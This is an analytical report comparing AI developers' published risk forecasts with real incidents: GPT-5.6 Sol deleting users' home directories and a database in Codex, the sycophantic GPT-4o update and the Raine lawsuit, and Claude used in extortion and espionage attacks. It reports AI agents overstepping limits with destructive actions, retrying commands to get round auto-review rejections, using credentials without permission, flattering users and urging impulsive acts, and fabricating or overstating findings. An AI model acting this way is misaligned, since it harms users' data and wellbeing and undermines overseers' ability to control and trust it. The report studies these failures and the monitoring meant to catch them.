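Part of the increase may come from the way OpenAI measured it. The monitor evaluates the model's written reasoning, and in a separate test Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did. The monitor could therefore flag more deletions even if Sol deleted no more often.

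OpenAI also tested for destructive actions. It planted a user's changes and data in parts of the workspace that the agent was likely to overwrite, then checked whether they survived.

| Model | Left the user's data intact | Left it intact and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

OpenAI judged that Sol "remains strong" at avoiding overwrites, with a score slightly below GPT-5.5's. But the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about two-fifths. These figures don't predict the rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes.

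### What users reported in July

The first widely read report came from Matt Shumer, a technology investor and founder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer was using Codex's high-autonomy Ultra mode for a cleanup task on July 10. A sub-agent reviewing the work got a folder's location wrong and ran a command to delete Shumer's entire home directory, which holds a user's personal files. Shumer stopped it partway, but most of the files were already gone.

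Three days later the developer Bruno Lemos reported losing a production database. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which Sol wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables. A third developer, Joey Kudish, lost some files and restored them from backups.

### OpenAI's explanation and the August fix

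Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, gave an explanation that Willison (2026) quoted on July 16. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened under these conditions:

- The user had turned on full access mode and was running Codex without a sandbox, which limits what the agent can change.
- Auto-review was off. This feature has a second AI agent approve or reject risky actions.
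- The model tried to redefine $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the home directory, so that it pointed to a temporary folder.
- The model then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

The last two steps are an easy mistake to make because redefining $HOME in one terminal session does not change it in another. A cleanup command that uses $HOME in the second session will delete the user's real files.

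Sottiaux called this an honest mistake that happened "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). OpenAI planned to update the developer message (the standing instructions it gives the model), steer users towards safer modes and add safeguards to the software that runs the model's commands. Sottiaux also promised a detailed post-mortem within days.

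The details of the August fix come from second-hand accounts. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as $HOME, stricter automatic checks on deletion commands, and extra safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Decoder, adds that Codex now verifies the target before deleting anything and that OpenAI closed off a way users could turn on full access unintentionally. Neither account gives the number of people affected or the number of sessions.

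The extra training could not have protected Codex users immediately. OpenAI released an updated Sol in ChatGPT on August 6, but Codex was still running the July version.

### How each component compares

| Component | Forecast | What happened | Can outsiders judge the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard type | Careless or unauthorised deletion | Sol deleted files and a database | Yes, OpenAI named the hazard |
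| Context | Measured on employees, with a warning that public use may differ | Mostly full access without a sandbox or auto-review | Partly |
| Probability | Higher than GPT-5.5, but "low" | "A handful" of reports | No, the number of sessions is unknown |
| Severity | Level 3 | Losses ranged from files with backups to most of a home directory | Partly, because the scale does not measure loss |
| Trajectory | Worse than the previous model | Reports began a day after general release | Only roughly |

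OpenAI listed the right hazard, but its main example involved a different kind of failure from the home-directory deletions. With the virtual machines, Sol deliberately acted on targets the user hadn't named. With the home directory, it tried to delete a temporary folder and deleted the wrong directory. Training a model to ask permission helps with the first problem but may not help with the second, because the model may not ask before deleting what it has misidentified as its own temporary files. Checking the target of each deletion would help with both. The card did mention carelessness, so the problem with the assessment was a lack of detail.

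The explanation doesn't cover every case. The loss of Lemos's database didn't involve $HOME, and a check on file paths wouldn't stop an agent from running tests that empty a database. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes another way to lose a home directory. On August 4, a Windows user asked Codex to audit files from past sessions. One file contained Codex's own safety instructions, and the computer ran part of that text as a command. Someone who counted all these events as "deletions" would get the hazard type right but could still choose a fix that prevented only one of them.

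Hindsight also makes the warning look more prominent than it was. The card listed the virtual-machine case alongside two others. In one, Sol presented a research result as verified when it had not been computed, and in the other, Sol used login credentials without permission. Nothing in that passage singled out deletion as the most likely of the three to hurt customers.

### Why outsiders can't check the rate

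"A handful of reports" can't be turned into a rate, because OpenAI has not published the number of Codex sessions and nobody knows how many people lost files without reporting it. "Extremely rarely" has the same weakness as "absolute rates remain low", so neither statement can confirm the other.

The reports also don't show that Sol deleted files more often than GPT-5.5 in public use. Lemos wrote that nothing like this had happened with any other model, but one developer's experience is weak evidence about a rare event. OpenAI's own monitoring of employees is better evidence that the company got the direction right.

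The system card for the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, later reported how often the monitor flagged Sol. OpenAI ran both models on 54,218 tasks from employees, and Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above, or about one per 740 tasks (0.135%). A developer who gave the agent 20 tasks a day would see one roughly every five weeks, which many people wouldn't call low. However, the flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour besides deletion. OpenAI had also expanded the monitor's categories from 6 to 11 since July, so the figure may not match the one behind the original claim.

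### Was context the main error?

The number of people who lose data depends on more than the model's behaviour:

losses = sessions × attempts per session × share of attempts that nothing blocks × share of deletions without a backup

OpenAI's simulation addressed only the second factor. Suppose Sol attempts a disastrous deletion once in 100,000 sessions, both inside and outside the company. If safeguards block 95% of attempts in employees' sessions, one in 2 million of those sessions will end in disaster. If they block only 50% of attempts in the public's sessions, the rate will be one in 200,000, ten times as high, even though the model behaves exactly as forecast.

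Some evidence suggests that something like this happened. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan (2026) found that every reported deletion had occurred in full access mode with no sandbox. Alone, this would be weak evidence, since most deletions would happen in full access if most people used it. But a sandbox that confines the agent to its project folder should stop it from deleting a home directory, which is a good reason to expect the pattern. However, Vaughan's "every" is stronger than OpenAI's "most commonly", and he relied mostly on developers' social media posts.

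OpenAI's employees may have had better protection than the public. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) wrote in April that auto-review had increased OpenAI's confidence in running long tasks internally without a person watching. They also described full access as a mode that "removes friction at the expense of oversight". So OpenAI knew that the public had a riskier mode. But the system card does not specify how many of the simulated tasks ran with full access, or estimate a rate for people who used it.

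OpenAI also had warnings from users. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of GPT-5.4 reported on March 7 that Codex had emptied a project and then deleted files from the desktop and other folders. Another user in the thread had asked Codex to delete unnecessary project files and lost 700 GB from across the drive. Both had given Codex full access. The users' accounts can't establish the cause, but they described the same kind of harm in the same mode four months before Sol's release.

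Context is therefore the most likely source of the main error. Calling it a wrong forecast goes too far, because OpenAI warned that its results might not carry over to public use and published no estimate for the public. The fix is to measure the rate separately for each permission mode, including full access.

### The severity scale didn't measure loss

Kudish recovered his files, but Shumer lost most of a home directory and Lemos lost a working database. All three incidents could count as level 3 because a reasonable user would strongly object to each. The scale has no higher level for permanent loss. Level 4 depends on whether the model was following a misaligned plan, so an agent that accidentally wiped a hospital's records would stay at level 3.

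This makes sense for a scale meant to detect misaligned models, but it can't be used to forecast harm. A severity forecast would have estimated how much data a typical deletion destroys and how often people can recover it. OpenAI published neither estimate, so the July losses don't show that it underestimated severity. The incident databases don't provide this information either. The severity field in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* contains only the words "AI incident".

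### The cautious prompting that OpenAI dropped

According to the card, OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful about overwriting data. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites "without relying on extra cautious prompting", partly so that the model could work more independently. After the deletions, OpenAI added instructions to the developer message again.

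The public evidence doesn't establish that dropping the old instructions caused the deletions. OpenAI has not shown that the old wording covered variables such as $HOME. The March reports involved GPT-5.4, which probably had the extra instructions, so the instructions apparently didn't prevent every deletion. A company might also add an instruction after an incident simply because that is the fastest thing to change.

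OpenAI later tested Sol on simulated office tasks with and without a policy telling it when to ask for confirmation. Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of runs without the policy and 0.0% with it, which shows that instructions can make a difference. But these tasks took place in applications such as email and web browsers, while the July deletions came from commands on developers' own machines. To find out whether the old instructions contributed to those deletions, OpenAI could run Sol on the same Codex tasks with and without those instructions and count how often it deletes files.

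### Did OpenAI accept the risk, or did users?

One could argue that OpenAI made no forecasting error. It described the hazard, expected it to become more common, judged the rate low enough and released the model. On this reading, OpenAI accepted the risk of deletions in exchange for a more independent agent.

The card supports this reading up to a point, but it sets no maximum acceptable rate of deletions, so nobody can check whether the actual rate was within it. OpenAI's response also counts against this reading. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports Sottiaux's view that the behaviour was undesirable even when people deliberately ran the model without protection. That suggests OpenAI had not knowingly accepted this outcome, though the company may have accepted it and changed its mind when Shumer's post reached millions of people. Only a dated internal record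 of the release decision could show which happened.

Others might blame the users, who turned off the protections. Shumer acknowledged using full access, and the forum user who lost 700 GB accepted part of the blame. OpenAI had offered auto-review as a middle option since April and had advised supervision in its card.

But a risk assessment has to predict how people will really use a product, including in ways its developer advises against, so users' choice of a risky mode doesn't make the forecast right. People also had practical reasons to leave the sandbox. A third user in the forum thread, who lost 240 GB, had turned on full access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. If some people could turn on full access unintentionally, as Renascence reports, then not everybody chose it. Advice to supervise the agent is also hard to reconcile with a high-autonomy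 mode in which sub-agents check one another's work.

The protected modes weren't perfect either. In a test where auto-review had just rejected an action, Sol tried to get round the rejection in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured setup.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is safer

On the 54,218 matched tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. As with the comparison between Sol and GPT-5.5, the monitor relies on the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour.

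In the office tasks, Astra took no destructive actions even without the confirmation policy. Sol had also scored 0.0% with the policy, which is the default for users, but it had deleted people's files in July. A zero on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model will not delete files in Codex. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the largest improvements were in tests resembling the Hugging Face incident and that more realistic settings still showed comparable misalignment. The office tasks only partly support this. Under the default policy, the overall rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 8.0% for Sol to 3.0% for Astra, but the rate of unauthorised transactions fell only from 7.4% to 4.3%.

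Complaints about destructive actions have continued with another model in the family, GPT-6 Sol. By early November, a Codex user, lasertiger, had reported in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that the agent wrecked a server after being told to restart it, and that the damage cost more than $10,000. Nobody has publicly verified the report, and one case can't show whether such events are becoming more or less common.

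OpenAI is now better able to find out. Since Astra's release, it has run its misalignment monitor on all public use of the model that involves tools. If it also recorded each session's permission mode and whether the user recovered the data, it could count the destructive deletions in public use and compare that count with a forecast.

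## GPT-4o, flattery and harm in long conversations

OpenAI was right to warn about deleted files but gave no usable rate. It made two other errors with GPT-4o, an older model that was ChatGPT's default until August 2025. In April 2025 the company released an update that made the model excessively flattering, and none of its launch tests measured flattery. It had also published no estimate of how the risk to people in distress might grow over a long conversation.

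### What the 2024 system card said about emotional reliance

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* is the closest thing to a public forecast of emotional harm from GPT-4o. It came out on August 8, 2024, about three months after the model, and OpenAI has since replaced many of the tests in it.

OpenAI discussed emotional reliance as one of the model's possible effects on society. In early tests, some people wrote to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, using phrases such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought that a human-sounding voice could strengthen this effect, and that a model that remembers details about its users could make them dependent on it.

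| Component | What the card said about emotional reliance |
|---|---|
| Hazard type | Named |
| Context | Greater risk with voice and memory; more diverse users still to be studied |
| Probability | No estimate |
| Severity | Early cases "appear benign"; no estimate for worse ones |
| Trajectory | Effects over longer periods need "continued investigation" |

The card's overall risk rating of "medium" didn't cover this hazard. OpenAI based the rating on four categories (cybersecurity, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, and autonomy), and only persuasion was rated medium.

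OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers try to make GPT-4o misbehave, and self-harm was one of their topics. Three of the four rounds of testing included conversations with several turns. But a tester's session is much shorter than months of daily use, and OpenAI reported no rate of emotional reliance for conversations of any length.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was behaving badly. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

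"Sycophancy" is the usual term for a model's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its second and longer post-mortem, reports that the GPT-4o update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The likely cause was a combination of changes to the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

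A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and user ratings have 30%, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

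Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

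The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained to win their approval will also do well in a trial that measures approval. In its first post-mortem, the company also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and a brief trial also measures only short-term feedback.

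### Was flattery an unknown hazard?

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec, the company's rulebook for how models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. A thread on its forum, also called *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to a randomised trial that OpenAI had run with the MIT Media Lab on the psychological effects of chatbots. But none of this research had become part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch test tracked sycophancy.

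One could still call this an error of hazard type, since a hazard left off the launch list affects the release decision no more than one nobody has thought of. But the fix is different, because OpenAI already knew about this hazard and a wider search would not have helped. The company needed a test for it and a rule that a bad result could stop a launch, and it promised both. It also promised to block launches based on testers' impressions where it had no good measurement. That is a sensible response, although hindsight bias probably makes the testers' vague unease look more predictive than it was.

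How people used ChatGPT was also part of the problem. OpenAI wrote that people were using it for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery about a cover letter does little harm, but someone who asks whether to leave a marriage may act on the answer. A company that tested for flattery only on everyday writing tasks would underestimate how much harm it could do.

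The public record doesn't show how badly OpenAI misjudged the probability. The company writes system cards for major launches, but it expected this update to be "fairly subtle", didn't announce it proactively and put too little information in the release notes. It hasn't published a rate of sycophancy for the April version or a count of people harmed by it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, a fall of 64%. In an early trial with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The test therefore predicted the real improvement fairly well, though it compared scores and the trial compared frequencies. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the graders missed some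 subtle form of flattery, the training wouldn't have removed it and the results might not show it.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. The flattering update came out about two weeks later, so it can't have contributed to his death. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the earlier versions of GPT-4o that he had been using since September 2024.

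In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), the parents allege that their son began by asking ChatGPT for help with schoolwork and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by December. They allege that ChatGPT sometimes suggested he seek help but also gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

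That increase doesn't by itself show that a larger share of his messages was alarming, because he was also using ChatGPT much more. The parents allege that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it, and that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. But 20 warnings a week about one teenager would matter to someone deciding whether to intervene, however many other messages he sent.

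OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's answer to the court, which states that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

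Both accounts of the chats could be largely true. ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still have given dangerous replies at other times. Earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out that ChatGPT contributed to the death, since a death can have several causes. The court will have to decide what happened. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined several similar cases into one proceeding. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which also represents the Raines, announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

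### OpenAI's statement about long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It said that the company's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also found that its filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

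The statement is about ChatGPT in general and doesn't establish what happened in Raine's conversations, but it does show that trajectory was the weak part of the 2024 assessment. OpenAI had listed emotional reliance and tested for self-harm content, but it had left the effect of time for later research. This was a missing forecast, since OpenAI had given no figure that later events could contradict. OpenAI wrote that it had learned about the weakening "over time" but gave no date, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew when it released GPT-4o.

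### Why tests of single replies miss a growing risk

If pₜ is the chance that reply *t* is dangerous when all the earlier ones were safe, then over a conversation of *n* replies

P(at least one dangerous reply) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A test that asks one question and grades one answer measures only p₁. Suppose the chance rises as a conversation goes on:

| Replies | Chance that each one is dangerous | Chance of at least one in this stretch |
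|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 21–100 | 1 in 1,000 | 7.7% |
| 101–200 | 1 in 100 | 63% |

Over all 200 replies, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is 66%. A developer that tested only first replies and assumed the rate stayed constant would have estimated that chance at 2%.

Grading a random sample of real replies can fail to show that long conversations are more dangerous. Suppose there are 999 five-reply conversations for every 200-reply conversation. About 30 in every 100,000 replies will then be dangerous. That rate sounds low, but two-thirds of the dangerous replies come from the long conversations. A developer would notice this only if it broke the rate down by conversation length.

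The Raines use GPT-4o's scores to make a similar argument. They state that it gave safe answers to 100% of requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but only 73.5% in the multi-turn tests published with GPT-5. The gap suggests that length matters, but length can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had deliberately made the multi-turn set harder and expected lower scores on it. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would have to make the same request at message 1, message 50 and message 200 of otherwise similar conversations.

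### How many users show signs of distress

The figures below are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

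The suicide figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026, so 0.15% of users is between 750,000 and 1.35 million people a week, and 0.07% is between 350,000 and 630,000.

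The true numbers could be quite different. Suppose that 0.10% of users, or 1,000 in every million, really show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else will flag 800 true cases and about 700 false ones, or 0.15% of users. Nearly half of the flagged people would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, but it didn't publish the detector's error rates. It also warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

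### What these figures can't show about causation

The estimates count people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT. They don't measure how many were already distressed, how many got worse because of ChatGPT, or how many got useful help from it. The figure would be 0.15% whether ChatGPT had no effect on these people or made a tenth of them worse. A higher rate than in the general population wouldn't prove harm either, because people who are struggling may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

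OpenAI also reported that its October update had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. That is evidence about ChatGPT's replies, and the effect on users remains unknown. To estimate harm, one would need

harm = people at risk × share who receive a dangerous reply × extra harm caused by such a reply

The October figures relate to the first factor. The 65% reduction relates to the second, but without a starting rate it doesn't show how many people still receive dangerous replies. None of the figures measures the third.

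A randomised trial could measure some of these effects by assigning people to use a chatbot in different ways and comparing their wellbeing afterwards. It would have to be very large to detect an effect on something as rare as suicide, and nobody could ethically assign people to a chatbot believed to be dangerous. It would be more practical for OpenAI to give a safer model to a random half of its users a few weeks before the rest, then compare how often people in each half later showed signs of crisis. Even then, a safer model might change what people write to ChatGPT without changing how they feel.

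### Tests of longer conversations

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI was still developing tests for emotional reliance and mental-health crises. It published the first results that October in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The version of GPT-5 used in ChatGPT since August gave acceptable replies in only 27% of the difficult mental-health conversations and 51% of those about emotional reliance. After the October update, the scores rose to 93% and 98%.

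The improvement looks larger than it would in ordinary use because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. If a model's replies vary between attempts, some of those failures were due to chance, and even an equally good model would do better on a second attempt.

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists from its own network review more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found the October model a smaller but still substantial improvement over GPT-4o.

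| Topic | Replies reviewed | Fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 677 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% |

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of their judgements, so even experts often disagree about what ChatGPT should say.

Later models haven't improved steadily. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported that the new Instant model scored 88% on mental health, down from 94% for the October model, and 95% on emotional reliance, down from 99%. The August model's emotional reliance score is 69% in the same card but was 51% in the addendum. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, and this difference shows that readers shouldn't compare scores across cards. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, the scores on the standard self-harm test are 84% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 94% for GPT-5.2,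 and 88% for both GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5.

In early 2026 OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes, so a conversation can drift in a dangerous direction. The tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that they grade every reply, whereas OpenAI's standard tests grade only the last one. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than earlier models on all of these mental-health tests.

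These tests come much closer to measuring trajectory, but the published score is the share of acceptable messages, which can hide how many conversations go wrong. Suppose a developer runs 100 conversations of 50 replies each and finds 50 dangerous replies. The score is 99% whether all 50 are in one conversation or each is in a different one, but the share of conversations with a dangerous reply is 1% in the first case and 50% in the second.

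Risk can also build up over separate conversations, as it allegedly did for Raine over several months. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next for a limited time. In tests of suicide and self-harm cases, OpenAI's changes raised the rate of safe responses by 50% within one long conversation and by 39% across several. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

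For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI still forecast the rate of harmful mental-health replies by simulating only the last reply in each conversation. That forecast could be right on average even if the model failed often in the longest conversations.

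## Cyberattacks with Claude and the speed of change

OpenAI published no estimate of how GPT-4o's risks would grow over a long conversation. Risks also grow over months, as attackers learn to use a model and companies release better ones. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic twice reported that people had used its Claude models to break into organisations' computer systems. By December 2026, OpenAI's newest models could take over a hardened test network without human help. The companies had described attacks like these in advance but had published much less about how soon to expect them.

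### What Anthropic wrote before the attacks

Anthropic gives each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which determines the safeguards it needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 explains that Opus 4 got the stricter ASL-3 because the company couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons, such as biological weapons. The level didn't depend on cyber risk, because Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyber capability. The extra safeguards focused on biological misuse.

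The table shows the models Anthropic released between February and September 2025, with their scores on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises.

| Model | Release | Safety level | Cybench exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February | ASL-2 | 35.9% within 10 tries |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May | ASL-2 | 22 of 39 within 30 tries |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | ASL-3 | 22 of 39 within 30 tries |
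| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | ASL-3 | 18 of 35 within 30 tries |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | ASL-3 | 76.5% within 10 tries |

Anthropic still used the level names to describe cyber dangers. "ASL-3" meant a model could substantially help unskilled attackers or let elite ones run more operations. "ASL-4" meant it could substantially help sophisticated state hackers or "massively scale up" their work. The May card's scenarios include unskilled criminals launching many more small attacks, and elite attackers running many operations at once, possibly with purpose-built software directing the model.

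Anthropic focused most on exercises in which the model had to attack several linked machines. Opus 4 solved two of the four and Sonnet 4 solved one. The company concluded that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It expected later models to improve but didn't estimate how fast.

For Opus 4.1, Anthropic ran only some of its cyber tests and called the improvement over Opus 4 incremental. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench exercises, up from 16 of the same 35 for Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) places the model below the ASL-4 thresholds in every domain the company evaluated, although there was no ASL-4 threshold for cyber.

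### The extortion case of August 2025

Later that August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude did much of the technical work and helped decide which data to steal and how much money to demand.

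The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, and some demands were higher, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). Anthropic didn't report how many victims paid, what share of the work Claude did or whether it made mistakes. The company concluded that one person with AI could now have the impact of a criminal team, and expected such attacks to become more common.

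### The espionage campaign of November 2025

The second case involved a group that Anthropic believes, with high confidence, was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and made it public in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives these main findings:

- The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.
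- Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.
- Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each operation.
- Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret.

Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It had predicted that Claude's cyber abilities would keep developing, but wrote that what stood out was "how quickly they have done so at scale".

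### How much Claude did on its own

The 80–90% figure covers the execution of tasks. People chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, and decided what to take. In Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to six hours, and a person then spent 2 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. People accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the time in those examples, but a far larger share of the decisions that determined who was attacked and what was stolen.

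Anthropic may also have missed some of the human work. It based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, and it can see only what people do with Claude. The attackers had to build the software that directed Claude and check Claude's claims, because so many were wrong. They could have done much of this work outside Claude.

The word "autonomous" has no fixed scale either. In August, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described Claude as "executing the operation end-to-end" in the extortion case, according to OODA Loop. In November, Anthropic said humans were "very much still in the loop" in the same case. Both descriptions can be true if Claude carried out every stage under a person's direction, but a reader who saw only the first would have thought the campaign reported in November was a much smaller change.

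Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic has the logs and its public report names no victims and lists no technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own networks. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable, and it used the case to recommend AI for cyber defence. But it also had to admit that its product had helped spies, so it isn't clear that self-interest would lead it to exaggerate. The evidence that the campaign happened is stronger than the evidence that Claude had any particular degree of autonomy.

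### A known kind of attack, with models already assessed

| Component | Forecast in May 2025 | What happened | Can outsiders judge the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard type | More small attacks by criminals; elite groups running many operations at once | Extortion by one criminal; a state-sponsored group attacking about 30 targets | Yes, Anthropic had described similar attacks |
| Context | With safeguards, a score of nearly 100% for handling malicious coding requests safely | Attackers disguised their requests as legitimate security work | Partly, because the tests may not have covered such disguises |
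| Probability | No estimate | Two large cases reported within three months | No |
| Severity | No "catastrophically risky" capabilities | Ransom demands mostly up to $500,000; unknown intelligence losses | Partly |
| Trajectory | Continued improvement, at no stated rate | Anthropic remarked on the speed | No |

Anthropic had foreseen this kind of attack, in which skilled attackers might use special software to run many operations at once. Its May scenarios weren't an exact match, since they involved non-state attackers and poorly resourced states, while the November group was well resourced. Anthropic had also tested Opus 4 with such software on three simulated networks, but it reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which gave readers no rate to compare with later attacks.

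The two cases also don't show that Anthropic underestimated severity. If all 17 victims in the August case had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. In May, Anthropic estimated that an average attack on a large company does damage in the millions or tens of millions of dollars. Ransoms are only part of the damage, but nothing Anthropic reported suggests a catastrophe. Anthropic gave no number for "massively" scaling up operations, so we can't tell whether a state group attacking 30 targets at once had done so.

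The campaign was under way before Sonnet 4.5 came out, and Anthropic hasn't named the version of Claude the attackers used. Unless they had access to an unreleased model, they used one that Anthropic had already assessed. The main change between the assessment and the attack was therefore in how people used Claude, which is a matter of context rather than trajectory, even though Anthropic was struck by the speed of change.

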